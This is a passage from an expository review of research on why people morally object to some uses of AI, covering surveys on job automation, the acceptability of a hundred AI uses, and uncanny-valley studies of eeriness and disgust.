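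The practical reasons may also be sincere. A woman who says that AI art puts illustrators out of work may be covering up a dislike of it, or that may be her real reason for opposing it. She would say the same thing either way, but a researcher could show her good evidence that illustrators were earning as much as before and see whether she dropped the objection or found another.

The fourth study is the most persuasive because it measured what people did. The researchers invited participants from two of the surveys back, 75 and 573 days later, for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. Those who had moralized AI more in the survey used it less. Someone one standard deviation above the average in moralization, which is higher than about five-sixths of participants, would use AI 42% less than someone at the average.

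The long gap makes it unlikely that people avoided AI just to be consistent with their earlier answers, but it doesn't prove that they avoided it out of moral conviction. People who think AI is morally wrong may also think it is inaccurate or have had less practice with it, and either could discourage them from using it. Others may have thought it fairer to the writer for a person to do the grading. Using AI 42% less is also not the same as refusing to use it, although many people who moralize AI more than average are not absolute opponents.

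### Jobs that people want to keep human

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults which jobs they would let AI do. The sample matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. Their working paper, *Performance or Principle* (October 2025), distinguishes objections that fade as AI improves from those that persist however good it becomes.

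In *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), each participant rated ten occupations picked at random from a list of 940. Participants read a standard description of each job and said whether AI should assist the workers with their main tasks, and whether it should take over those tasks completely. They answered first for AI as it is now, then again while imagining that AI could do the main tasks better than people and at a much lower cost.

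A majority supported automating 30.0% of the occupations with AI as it is now, and 58.3% if AI were better and cheaper. Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance is "contingent on perceived capability", as quoted in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

These totals are more reliable than the result for any single job. The survey produced 23,570 ratings, or about 25 for each occupation. With 25 raters, a job has majority support if 13 favour automating it, so one person's answer can change the result. Friis and Riley give 95% confidence intervals of 27.1% to 33.0% for current AI and 55.1% to 61.5% for advanced AI. These intervals are as wide as one would expect from a simple count of 940 occupations, so they probably leave out the uncertainty from having so few raters for each.

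Friis and Riley wrote seven items to measure moral objections to using AI in a particular job. One item is "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines." In another, participants say whether they would feel betrayed if they found out AI was doing the work. The average of a participant's seven answers is a "moral repugnance" score from 1 to 7. A job's score is the average for everyone who rated it.

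Another 25 people might have given the job a slightly different score. Friis and Riley therefore calculated a 95% confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing ratings to see how much the average varies. They classify AI in that job as morally repugnant if the whole interval is above 4 (the midpoint of the scale), morally permissible if the whole interval is below 4, and morally ambivalent if the interval includes 4.

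About 12% of occupations were classified as repugnant. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the paper, lists scores from both ends of the scale.

| High repugnance | Score | Low repugnance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
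| Administrative law judges | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

The figure of 12% depends partly on the size of the survey. Suppose the ratings of a job have a standard deviation of 1.8 points. With 25 raters, the interval extends about 0.7 points either side of the average, so the job needs an average of about 4.7 to count as repugnant. With 100 raters, about 4.35 would be enough. A larger survey would probably move some jobs from the ambivalent group into the repugnant group and others into the permissible one.

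Friis and Riley use "repugnance" in a sense that doesn't require disgust. They borrow the word from economics and sociology, where it helps to explain why some sales, such as those of human organs, remain taboo even when both sides would gain. Their scale covers betrayal, human dignity and absolute prohibitions. Someone could get the highest possible score on either of the two items above without feeling sick. For example, most people wouldn't be nauseated by a robot athlete that ran 100 metres in five seconds. They would probably just think that a race between robots isn't the sport they care about.

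Even the better and cheaper AI lacked majority support in 41.7% of occupations. Only about 12% counted as repugnant, so in at least about 30% of occupations, most people would not hand the work to AI even though they don't clearly regard automation as wrong. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard Business School article about the study, mentions bakers and nuclear power reactor operators among the jobs people hesitated to automate.

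Some of that reluctance may be about harm. Friis and Riley asked people to imagine AI that was good at the job, but such AI can still do damage. For anyone who objects to AI because it will put people out of work, the advanced scenario makes the expected harm worse, since a baker has more to fear from a machine that bakes better bread for less money. The share of jobs people would hand over if AI hurt nobody could therefore well be higher than 58.3%.

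People were much happier for AI to assist workers than to replace them. According to the same article, about 94% favoured current AI as an assistant, and nearly 96% favoured more advanced AI in that role. This counts against disgust as the usual reason for opposing automation. A disgusting thing tends to spoil whatever it touches, as the flyswatter spoiled the lemonade, so people disgusted by AI should dislike even a small amount of it in a job. Most participants seem to have minded losing the human worker more than having the machine there. These are overall figures, though, and people may still want no AI at all in a few jobs, perhaps including the clergy.

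### Raising the offer until people accept

When people say that no benefit would change their minds, it is hard to know how large a benefit they imagined. In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) designed an experiment in which participants instead get a series of specific offers. They registered it in May 2026 and planned to survey about 1,500 American adults later that month. The registration includes the design but no results.

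Participants read about either autonomous weapons or AI judges. In half of the cases the AI acts alone, and in the other half a person authorizes each decision or can override it. Each of the four groups has 375 people. Everyone first chooses between the present human system and an AI system that performs equally well.

Participants then choose again with an AI system that is 1% better than the human one, then 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% better. Those who still refuse at 30% get offers of 40%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Participants go through these offers separately for performance, equal treatment and cost. For the weapons, performance means military success, and the protection of civilians replaces equal treatment. Chan and Kurtis call people who refuse every offer never-switchers. They also test trade-offs, such as how much worse an AI judge could be at protecting public safety if it treated people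 more equally.

This method could find people whom a single question would misclassify. For example, a man might agree that no benefit could justify AI judges, then refuse one that is 30% fairer than a human but accept one that is 50% fairer. He strongly prefers human judges, but that preference is not a protected value.

Comparing the groups with and without human oversight could also help explain why people refuse. If far fewer people turn down every offer when a judge can overrule the AI, many of those who refuse without that oversight probably object to a machine having the final word. They might believe that only a person should send someone to prison, or fear errors that nobody could correct. Disgust at the machine would explain the difference less well, because the court uses the AI in both cases.

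Chan and Kurtis also test whether opponents will give up money. They have set aside $100 for a group that campaigns on the issue, either Stop Killer Robots for weapons or the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law for judges. Participants can keep the donation at $100, raise or lower it by $50, double it, cancel it, or let a computer decide at random. The researchers then pick one participant at random, carry out that person's choice and pay a bonus of 75 cents for keeping the donation at $100, 50 cents for changing it by $50, and nothing for doubling or cancelling it.

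An opponent who doubles the donation gives up a possible 75 cents to send the campaign another $100. That is some evidence of sincerity, but even a mild opponent might accept that trade. The method also has trouble identifying people who don't care either way. Chan and Kurtis expect them to let the computer choose, which would earn them 35 cents on average. But anyone who wanted the money would do better to keep the donation at $100, and would then look the same as someone who thought $100 was the right amount.

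After the choices, participants rate eight moral concerns, which Chan and Kurtis average into a "Moral Repugnance Index". Disgust is not one of the eight. The concerns include human dignity, accountability and whether a machine can be a moral agent, but also hacking and escalation, which are expected harms. Fear that an enemy will take control of the weapons would therefore raise a participant's repugnance score.

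### What a refusal can mean

Suppose a pollster asked the widower's family and the neighbour whether the law should prohibit replicas of the dead, whatever their risks and benefits. The sister and the son would agree. The neighbour might too, because he doesn't believe the risks could be small. If he did, the pollster would record all three as opposed regardless of consequences, though only one of them feels disgust.

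The neighbour doubts the pollster's assumption, just as participants doubted that Julie and Mark came to no harm. In Friis and Riley's study, support for automation nearly doubled when people imagined better AI, which shows that many people do take such assumptions seriously. But those who didn't change their answers may have doubted that AI could ever do the job so well.

For some jobs, the assumption that AI works well hardly makes sense to the person answering. A Catholic who believes that only an ordained priest can absolve sins would not accept that AI could outperform a priest at hearing confession, however wise its advice. Friis and Riley would count this refusal as one of principle, but to the Catholic, the machine can't do the job. Similarly, parents may think that part of what a childcare worker provides is the affection of a real person, which a program by definition can't provide.

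Other people accept the assumption and still refuse on principle, as the son does. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to generative AI, and why. Some reasons were practical, such as inaccurate output or outdated training data. Others concerned honesty, fairness and authenticity. An academic they call Leanne would let AI suggest the key points of a lecture but not write all of it, because "That wouldn't be my contribution". Bella, who works in marketing, would use it to extend an existing promotional image but not to create a whole poster, because she thought that would take away the integrity of art.

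Better AI would not remove Leanne's objection, because a lecture written by AI would not be her own work, however good it was. Nothing she says suggests disgust, and she is happy to use the same software for a smaller part of the task. These reasons come from a few professionals talking about their own work, so they can't show how common such objections are among the public. They do show that people can firmly object to one use of AI while using it for something very similar.

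People may also exaggerate how firm their opposition is. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) examined values that people say should never be traded for others, such as the belief that no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an old-growth forest. Asking participants to think of counterexamples had some effect on these values. Someone who would ban AI companions whatever their benefits may not have considered any exceptions, and might hesitate if asked about a dying patient who had no other company.

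But people can exaggerate their openness too. Riley points out that people can easily accept automation as a thought experiment but may be less comfortable when it happens. A parent who approves of automated school psychologists in a survey might object when the local school replaces one. So the opposition that would remain could be larger or smaller than stated refusals suggest.

To find out how much of the remaining opposition comes from disgust, researchers would have to measure both in the same people. Studies of modified food did this, and the connection between the two could be weak. When Cusimano and colleagues asked absolute opponents to write freely, few mentioned disgust. If AI is like modified food in this respect, many people who refuse to consider its benefits feel little or no disgust toward it.

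If a study did find disgust, researchers would still need to work out what caused it. *Dark personality traits spark moral disgust even when nobody gets hurt* (Dolan, 2026) reports three experiments on disgust and anger at other people's conduct. Participants' anger depended on how much harm someone's actions did, while their disgust depended on signs of bad character, such as sadism, even when nobody got hurt. Someone who reports disgust at a griefbot may therefore be reacting to the imitation itself, to the person who uses it or to the company that sells it. A less lifelike voice might satisfy the widower's sister if the voice repels her, but it would make no difference if she is repelled by a firm that charges her brother a monthly fee to talk to his dead wife.

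## Which qualities make people reject one use of AI and accept another?

Some uses of AI have far more opponents than others, but the surveys by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues don't show what the unpopular uses have in common. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses, from ordering groceries to launching nuclear weapons. Five qualities of a use predicted its average rating very accurately. Two of them, perceived risk and unnaturalness, were only weakly related. This counts against the idea that people object to AI only because of harm, although the study did not measure disgust.

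### A hundred uses and five qualities

The researchers tested twelve moral considerations on 120 people and kept the five that best predicted acceptability. These were whether the use is risky, benefits someone, is dishonest, is unnatural, or reduces accountability, making it harder to hold anyone responsible.

In the main survey, each participant saw 12 uses picked at random, either all personal or all organizational. They reported their experience with each use, then ticked whichever of the five qualities applied, and finally rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. About 70 people rated each use.

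The least acceptable use was letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear bombs (1.31), and the most acceptable was thanking an AI assistant (6.01). The table shows six of the uses in between, with the share of participants who ticked each quality.

| Use | Acceptability | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance with an AI robot | 1.89 | 42% | 11% | 26% | 97% | 12% |
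| An AI version of yourself for after your death | 2.42 | 30% | 20% | 30% | 92% | 3% |
| A self-driving car with nobody on board | 3.43 | 94% | 35% | 3% | 28% | 38% |
| AI that manages your personal finances | 4.25 | 79% | 44% | 1% | 7% | 38% |
| A rule that staff must be polite to AI | 4.45 | 6% | 31% | 5% | 65% | 13% |
| AI that orders your groceries | 5.74 | 16% | 80% | 0% | 6% | 20% |

How risky people found a use of AI had little to do with how unnatural they found it. Across all 100 uses, the correlation between the two was only .18, so they shared about 3% of their variation. Most people thought it risky to let AI manage their money, for example, but hardly anyone thought it unnatural. The reverse was true of a replica of oneself.

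Unnaturalness is harder to separate from benefit. The two had a correlation of −.62, so people tended to see less benefit in the uses they found more unnatural. They may dislike these uses because they see little benefit in them, but their dislike may also lead them to rate the benefit lower.

The researchers tested the five qualities with leave-one-out cross-validation. They fitted an equation to 99 of the 100 uses, then used it to predict how acceptable the remaining use would be from how many people had ticked each quality for it. Repeated for every use, these predictions explained 91.4% of the variance in average acceptability. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%.

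The gap of about 22 percentage points reflects dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability combined, so it overstates what unnaturalness adds. The test was also a little easier than it sounds, because some of the uses on the list are very similar. When the researchers left out romance with an AI robot, for example, they could still fit the equation using sex with an AI robot and romance with a chatbot.

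### One prediction by hand

Eriksson and colleagues also fitted separate equations for personal uses, organizational uses, and ways of treating AI itself, such as insulting it or shutting it down. Each coefficient below shows how many points the predicted rating changes when the share of people who tick that quality rises from 0% to 100%.

| | Starting value | Risk | Benefit | Dishonesty | Unnaturalness | Reduced accountability |
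|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal uses | 3.90 | −1.04 | +2.72 | −1.16 | −1.59 | −0.11 |
| Organizational uses | 5.92 | −1.64 | +1.05 | −2.27 | −2.62 | −0.99 |
| Treatment of AI | 6.44 | −2.01 | +0.26 | −2.73 | −2.74 | −0.81 |

Benefit had a statistically significant effect only for personal uses, and reduced accountability had one only for organizational uses. Risk, dishonesty and unnaturalness mattered in all three groups. The last row is the least reliable because the researchers estimated five effects from only 20 ways of treating AI.

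Romance with an AI robot is a personal use, so its predicted rating comes from the first row and the percentages in the earlier table:

3.90 − (1.04 × 0.42) + (2.72 × 0.11) − (1.16 × 0.26) − (1.59 × 0.97) − (0.11 × 0.12) = 1.91

The actual rating was 1.89. Unnaturalness lowers the prediction by 1.54 points, and risk lowers it by 0.44. If nobody had thought the relationship risky, the predicted rating would still be 2.34, well below the midpoint of 4. This suggests that proof of safety would not make such relationships widely acceptable, but the equation describes differences between uses, and people who change their minds about one use may not follow the same pattern.

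This close match is partly luck. The researchers fitted the equation to 40 personal uses that included this one, and its predictions for them are typically off by about 0.3 points. The equation predicts a rating of 2.40 for sex with an AI robot, but the actual rating was 1.99. Disgust might explain why people rejected it more than the five qualities predict, but errors of this size aren't unusual.

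The robot romance scores so badly more because participants saw hardly any benefit in it than because they found it unnatural. The equation gives AI that orders groceries 5.79, which is 3.89 points higher than the romance. The difference in perceived benefit accounts for 1.88 of those points, the difference in unnaturalness for 1.45, and differences in risk and dishonesty for nearly all the rest.

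### What "unnatural" measures

The unnaturalness scores probably reflect more than disgust. Disgust may explain why romance with a robot scored highest, but 65% of participants also thought it unnatural for a business to require politeness towards AI, and they probably meant that the rule was odd rather than disgusting. Similarly, 62% called it unnatural to let AI decide on nuclear launches, which is more likely to frighten people than to disgust them.

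People's answers also depended on what a technology was for. Sixty-four percent of participants thought it was unnatural to merge with AI to become smarter, but only 44% thought so when the purpose was to regain abilities lost through injury or illness. This difference suggests they were not reacting only to the idea of joining a machine to a human body.

The five boxes can miss why members of the widower's family object to the replica. The neighbour, who expects it to do damage, would tick "risky". The sister would probably tick "unnatural", but so might someone who finds the replica strange without feeling disgust. The son's objection is about consent, which has no box. He might tick "dishonest", even though nobody has lied to anyone.

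Lack of consent can't be the whole problem with replicas, though. Participants rated a scenario in which people create AI replicas of themselves, and so have presumably consented, but its average rating was only 2.42. Only 30% thought it risky, so the low rating is hard to explain by fear of harm alone. A study that also measured disgust could show whether the sister's reaction is common.

### Averages and verdicts

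The 91.4% figure applies to average ratings, which hide disagreement. If the sister rates a replica 1 and her brother rates it 7, their average is 4, although neither is neutral. Differences between uses accounted for only 36.7% of the variance in individual ratings. The rest reflects chance and differences between people.

Eriksson and colleagues also tried to predict each person's rating of each use. They combined other people's views of the use with an estimate of how much that person cared about each quality, based on their other 11 ratings. The predictions had a correlation of .51 with the actual ratings, compared with .30 when using only the person's average rating, but they still explained only about a quarter of the variance. A company could use the five qualities to predict which of its products will be unpopular much better than which customers will object.

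Participants may also have chosen which qualities to tick based on whether they already found the use acceptable. Someone who recoils from robot romance may tick "risky" and "unnatural" just to express disapproval. Participants ticked the qualities before they rated acceptability, but they could easily have made up their minds by then.

To check this, the researchers split each use's raters into those who found it acceptable and those who found it unacceptable. They calculated how often each group ticked each quality, then averaged the two rates with equal weight. This kept an unpopular use from scoring high on risk just because more of its raters found it unacceptable. These "acceptability-neutral" scores explained 46.6% of the variance in acceptability.

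Eriksson and colleagues think the true figure lies between 46.6% and 91.4%. The lower figure may be an underestimate. Some people reject a use because they see a risk that others miss, and the check removes this real effect along with the bias. The check also relies on very small groups. AI control of nuclear launches had an average rating of 1.31, so at most about five people can have found it acceptable. But the check doesn't remove all bias, because opponents of one use may be more hostile than opponents of another.

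Supporters and opponents agreed fairly well about which uses were riskier (a correlation of .69) and which were more unnatural (.59), but much less about which were more beneficial (.31). Perceived benefit therefore seems to depend more than the other qualities on whether people already approve of a use. It has the largest coefficient for personal uses, but the equation may exaggerate how much perceived benefit leads people to accept a use.

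### Why two qualities were enough in Germany

In a German survey, perceived risk and benefit explained 96.5% of the variance in how positive statements about AI seemed on average. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence*, asked 1,100 people about things AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 of 71 statements on how likely, risky and useful they were, and on whether they were positive or negative. The standardized coefficients were −.490 for risk and +.672 for benefit, and likelihood made no significant difference.

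The statement that AI "is a family member" scored 29 for risk on a scale from −100 to +100, below the average of 35 for all the statements. It scored −24 for benefit and −32 for overall value. The equation that Brauner and colleagues fitted predicts an overall value of about −30, which leaves almost nothing for unnaturalness to explain. This may suggest, but does not establish, that Germans judge AI by its consequences while Americans also care about whether it is natural.

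But the American survey asked how acceptable each use was, while the German survey asked whether the prospect was positive or negative, which is close to asking whether it is useful. A use can benefit someone and still seem wrong to them, as when a student gets a better mark for an essay that AI wrote. In the German survey, benefit and overall value had a correlation of .904 across the statements, so they may partly measure the same opinion. Participants also gave these ratings together, whereas participants in the American survey ticked qualities for all 12 uses before rating how acceptable any of them were.

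Eriksson and colleagues also point out that the German statements mostly concerned AI's capabilities and their results, while the American ones concerned what people do with AI. Some of the German statements include a harm or benefit, such as AI being "misused by criminals" or improving people's health. People can dislike the first and welcome the second without judging whether either is unnatural.

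The way the surveys measured risk may matter most. Germans rated it on a six-point scale, but Americans could only tick a box or leave it blank. In the American survey, 94% called AI control of nuclear launches risky, and 94% said the same of a self-driving car with nobody on board. These answers don't distinguish the danger of a nuclear war from that of a car crash, although the first use scored 1.31 for acceptability and the second 3.43. More people called the nuclear decision unnatural, so the equation could wrongly attribute some of the effect of its much greater danger to unnaturalness. A finer measure of risk would probably have raised the figure of 69.6% for risk and benefit alone.

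The German result has the opposite weakness, because Brauner and colleagues did not ask about unnaturalness. Someone who found an AI family member unnatural could have expressed that by calling it useless, so a low benefit score could reflect that objection. Researchers could settle much of this by asking the same people to rate the same uses for both value and acceptability, with graded scales for risk, benefit and unnaturalness.

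Neither survey supports the idea that objections to AI are mostly about harm in the narrow sense. In Germany, perceived benefit predicted overall value better than perceived risk did. People rated AI that creates valuable works of art as fairly safe (−11 for risk), but gave it −38 for benefit and −16 for overall value. A safety report would do little to change these people's minds. They aren't necessarily disgusted either, and may just see no use for it.

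### Experience and acceptance

In the American survey, people with more experience of AI found its uses more acceptable. People with more experience of a particular use were also more accepting of it, and they generally saw more benefit in it and thought it less risky, dishonest and unnatural. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third, these perceptions accounted for 43.9% of the link between experience and acceptance.

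In the version published in 2026, Eriksson and colleagues write that experience predicts higher acceptance "by improving perceptions of its moral qualities". The survey can't show this, because participants answered it only once. People who already approve of a use are more likely to try it, and a mediation analysis can't separate this from people coming to approve after trying it. Younger people and technology enthusiasts may also be more experienced and more accepting. In the German survey, people who felt better prepared to use AI saw less risk and more benefit in it, and were younger on average.

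Self-selection is a weaker explanation for organizational uses, since customers rarely choose whether a company answers them with a chatbot. But raters had almost no experience with the uses that people reject most. Average experience with robot romance was 1.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, which means that at most about four of the roughly 70 raters chose anything above the lowest answer. That is too few to show whether people who live with a robot partner come to find it natural.

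Some experiments have found that people become more favourable to AI after using ChatGPT, so familiarity may well have some effect. Outside the laboratory, however, use and approval don't always rise together. The Center for Social Informatics at the University of Ljubljana found that 80% of internet users in Slovenia used generative AI in May 2026, up from 51% in 2025, while concern about its future also grew. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that acceptance fell between surveys carried out in Switzerland before and after the boom, but does not identify the cause.

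These surveys describe whole populations, so the people who grew more worried may not be the ones who started using AI. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed the same 114 people for over a year. They seem to have become used to AI without liking it more. Their dependence on it rose slightly, from 6.0 to 6.9 on a scale from 5 to 20, while both their positive attitudes (3.84 to 3.65 on a five-point scale) and their negative attitudes (3.45 to 3.17) weakened.

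## Is the unease that humanlike robots cause a form of disgust?

Eriksson and colleagues described each use of AI in words, so the people who rejected romance with a robot did so without seeing one. People who see a very lifelike robot often find it eerie, and some researchers think this feeling comes from an evolved disgust at signs of disease. So far the evidence suggests that disgust is at most part of eeriness. Few experiments have measured disgust directly, and most results fit just as well with unease about something that looks wrong. It is unclear whether people who find a robot eerie want rules against it.

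### Mori's valley and the eeriness scale

The idea of the uncanny valley comes from a 1970 essay by the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori, available in an authorized English translation as *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012). Mori predicted that people's affinity for a robot would rise as it became more humanlike, drop sharply just before full likeness, and recover as it became impossible to tell from a healthy person. His graph places a prosthetic hand in the dip and a corpse at the lowest point, or a zombie if the figure moves.

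Mori called the dip *bukimi no tani*. The English name, "uncanny valley", first appeared in a 1978 book by Jasia Reichardt, according to *An Uncanny Mind* (Kageki, 2012). *No Place for Robots*, a critique of the idea, disputes the translation of *bukimi* as "uncanny" and criticizes people for treating the valley almost as a law of nature. Mori based the idea only on anecdotes, as *A reappraisal of the uncanny valley* (Burleigh and Schoenherr, 2015) points out. Researchers have since run many experiments, and more than two-thirds of them found the effect, according to *Creepy cats and strange high houses* (Diel and MacDorman, 2021).

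Mori's example of a corpse is a poor guide to how people feel about robots. Curtis and colleagues list dead bodies among the things that disgust people everywhere, so someone can recoil from a corpse because it is dead, not because it looks almost human. In *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025) therefore don't count reactions to zombies and corpses as examples of the uncanny valley effect.

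Researchers now usually measure eeriness with pairs of opposing words. Diel and MacDorman's participants rated a picture by marking a point on each of three lines, which ran from dull to weird, routine to eerie, and bland to creepy. The average position, from 0 to 100, was the picture's eeriness score. None of these pairs includes a word for disgust. Of the 53 studies that Alipour and colleagues reviewed, 38 measured eeriness or creepiness, but only two of the other 15 measured disgust.

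Many researchers measure warmth separately from eeriness, because people can feel cold towards someone without finding them creepy. *Individual differences predict sensitivity to the uncanny valley* (MacDorman and Entezari, 2015) gives the example of a colleague who wins a promotion purely on good looks. In the paper's experiment, students watched videos of six figures, including a robot vacuum cleaner, three androids (robots built to look human) and a man. They rated an android called Jules both the eeriest and the warmest of the six. In its video, Jules tells its creator how painful it will be to part from him.

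### What might make a robot eerie

According to the disease-avoidance theory, small flaws in an almost human face look like symptoms of disease, and people react to them as they would to a rash. The more human the figure, the stronger the reaction should be, because people catch diseases most easily from closely related organisms. This is the only main explanation that clearly requires disgust.

Another theory is that androids remind people of death, since they can look like dead people who have started to move. In a 2005 experiment by MacDorman, people who had seen an uncanny android more strongly preferred others who shared their worldview. Some psychologists interpret this as a defence against thoughts of dying. On this theory, the unease would be fear or anxiety.

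Other researchers think mismatched features cause the unease, such as a human voice coming from a mechanical head. The psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch proposed a similar-sounding explanation in 1906, that people dislike not knowing what category a thing belongs to, especially whether it is alive. The two explanations differ, since a robot with a lifelike head on a metal body has mismatched features, but nobody doubts that it is a robot.

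To compare these two explanations, Strait, Floerke and colleagues showed 72 people 60 photographs of robots and humans (*Understanding the Uncanny*, 2017). Each photograph stayed on the screen for 12 seconds unless the viewer pressed a key to remove it.

| Photographs | Average eeriness | Viewings ended early |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical robots | 2.50 | 30% |
| Robots with mismatched features | 6.09 | 46% |
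| Robots that viewers could mistake for people | 3.57 | 32% |
| Ordinary people | 1.26 | 37% |
| People with bionic limbs | 4.50 | 27% |
| People in contact lenses that blacked out their eyes | 6.05 | 48% |

Robots with mismatched features caused far more unease than robots that were hard to categorize. Viewers misclassified about a quarter of the most lifelike robots, but found them only a little eerier than the mechanical ones and removed them barely more often.

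Most viewers who pressed the key to remove ordinary people said they were bored, while those who removed the mismatched robots most often said they were unnerved. Viewers found people with bionic limbs eerier than ordinary people but looked at them for longer, usually out of interest. If eeriness were disgust at a damaged body, they should have looked away sooner, although some may have felt that looking away would be rude.

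Another explanation for the unease is based on how people see faces. They take in the arrangement of the eyes, nose and mouth as a whole, which psychologists call configural processing, and they notice very small errors in it. The best-known demonstration is the Thatcher illusion. A photograph of a face looks grotesque when the eyes and mouth are turned upside down, but if the whole photograph is then turned upside down, most viewers can't see anything wrong with it. People may inspect a nearly human robot's face as closely as a real one and notice its small errors.

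The last explanation is that humanlike robots make people uneasy because they seem to have minds. In 2012 Kurt Gray, one of the psychologists behind the dyadic theory of morality, and Daniel Wegner found that people felt more uneasy about machines that seemed to have a mind and be able to feel. On this view, even a computer with no face could be eerie if it seemed able to feel. Diel and MacDorman note that other researchers have reproduced the finding. Alipour and colleagues object that Gray and Wegner used only one android, and that one android can't show whether there is an uncanny valley.

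Several of these explanations could be true at once, because they don't all answer the same question. Mismatched features and disturbed face processing might explain which robots cause unease, but not what the unease feels like. MacDorman and Entezari think purely cognitive theories leave out the macabre quality of the experience. A mismatched face could cause disgust, fear or something else, so evidence for the mismatch explanation doesn't rule out disgust.

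### The case for disgust

Burleigh and Schoenherr cite a 2008 study by Ho and colleagues in which disgust explained a significant part of people's eeriness ratings. But Villacampa, Ingram and colleagues (2019) review the same study in *Applying an implicit approach to research on the uncanny feeling* and describe eeriness and creepiness as associated mainly with fear, and also with disgust, nervousness and shock.

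MacDorman and Entezari studied which people find androids eerie. At least 489 American students filled in personality questionnaires and then rated the six videos. One questionnaire was the "animal reminder" part of a standard disgust sensitivity test, which measures disgust at reminders that humans have mortal bodies. Students who scored higher on it found the androids eerier, with a correlation of .34, compared with only .18 for general anxiety.

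The questionnaire is a doubtful measure of disgust, however. Only three of its eight items mention disgust, and MacDorman and Entezari say it probably detects fear as well. Its items include touching a dead body, seeing a preserved human hand in a jar, and watching someone take out a glass eye. Two of the three androids had open skulls, and one of those was only a head, with wires showing through the back. It is not surprising that students who would be bothered by a hand in a jar disliked them. The result may reflect a reaction to severed body parts more than to robots that look nearly human.

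Students who believed that humans are fundamentally different from robots also reacted badly to the androids, but their belief predicted a lack of warmth (a correlation of −.37 with warmth) better than it predicted eeriness (.28). Scores on the animal-reminder questionnaire predicted eeriness (.34) better than a lack of warmth (−.21). Some people may therefore dislike androids because of a conviction about what humans are, which is closer to a principled objection than to disgust.

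The most striking evidence comes from measurements of saliva. In an earlier experiment, researchers in Hamburg had noticed that secretory immunoglobulin A, an antibody that helps protect the mouth and airways from infection, rose after people met virtual humans, whether or not the virtual humans sneezed. The figures looked odd in several ways: they went cross-eyed when someone approached, their smiles didn't reach their eyes, and their upper bodies were twisted. But this oddness may not explain the rise, because the team had collected most of the data during the COVID-19 pandemic, when any stranger without a mask might have seemed a threat.

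Diekhof, Kastner and colleagues (2025), in *The uncanny valley effect and immune activation in virtual reality*, repeated the test after the emergency was over. They tested 74 healthy people and analysed the results of 66. Of these, 23 met the odd figures, 20 met versions without the oddities and 23 met cartoon characters. Wearing a headset, each participant had to walk up to ten figures at a bus stop and hold eye contact with each one until it smiled, which took about 15 seconds. Participants therefore couldn't keep their distance, as people normally would from someone who looked ill.

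| Figures | Antibody before (µg/mL) | Antibody after (µg/mL) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 22.9 | 50.8 | +27.8 |
| Realistic | 37.1 | 36.6 | −0.6 |
| Cartoon | 33.6 | 33.5 | −0.1 |

Levels of the antibody more than doubled in the group that encountered the odd figures and stayed about the same in the other two. Participants rated the odd and the realistic figures as about equally human, so the oddities seem to have mattered more than how human the figures looked. In the University of Hamburg's *Uncanny virtual humans trigger immune response* (2025), Diekhof says this shows that people perceive such deviations as a potential health threat, even in artificial images.

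Participants as a whole rated the odd figures somewhat eerier than the others, but within the group that met the odd figures, people who found them eerier did not have a larger immune rise (a correlation of −.14, not significant). Anxiety didn't predict the rise either, and the only clear predictor was how involved people felt in the virtual world. Diekhof and colleagues conclude that the immune response is automatic and largely independent of conscious judgement.

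That may be right, but then the result is little evidence about eeriness, which is a conscious feeling. Participants rated the figures for human likeness, attractiveness and eeriness, but not for disgust, so nobody knows whether the people whose antibody rose were disgusted. Brief stress can also raise the same antibody.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. The group that met the odd figures started with the lowest level, and a group that starts low by chance tends to rise when measured again. The three groups' levels did not differ significantly afterwards. The study justifies a larger one, ideally with a group that meets frightening but healthy-looking figures.

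### Upside-down windows and fear of clowns

Diel and MacDorman tested nine classes of theory in one experiment. They had 136 people rate 50 pictures, chosen because the theories make different predictions about them. None of the pictures showed a robot. The table shows how much eerier each kind of picture was rated than its ordinary counterpart, and whether each of two theories predicted the increase. Threat avoidance includes avoiding disease.

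| Pictures | Increase in eeriness | Face processing | Threat avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces with distorted proportions | 55.1 | Predicted | Predicted |
| People with severe facial disfigurements | 52.5 | Predicted | Predicted |
| Human faces with upside-down eyes and mouths | 49.1 | Predicted | Predicted |
| Diseased body parts, compared with ordinary faces | 41.5 | Predicted | Predicted |
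| Cat faces with upside-down eyes and mouths | 30.9 | Predicted | Predicted |
| Unfamiliar computer-made objects | 26.7 | Not predicted | Not predicted |
| Houses with upside-down doors and windows | 13.0 | Predicted | Not predicted |

Both theories also predicted that turning features upside down would have a bigger effect on humans than on cats, and on cats than on houses. Of the nine effects in total, configural processing and an extended theory of unusual features each predicted eight, and threat avoidance predicted seven.

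Configural processing therefore correctly predicted one more effect than threat avoidance did, the effect for houses. A house can't be infectious, so disease avoidance can't explain why upside-down windows are eerie. But the windows made houses only slightly eerier, and disease avoidance could still explain part of the much larger effect for human faces. The number of correct predictions also depends on generous assumptions, such as counting a face with an upside-down mouth as a sign of illness. Diel and MacDorman warn that it depends partly on which hypotheses they chose to test.

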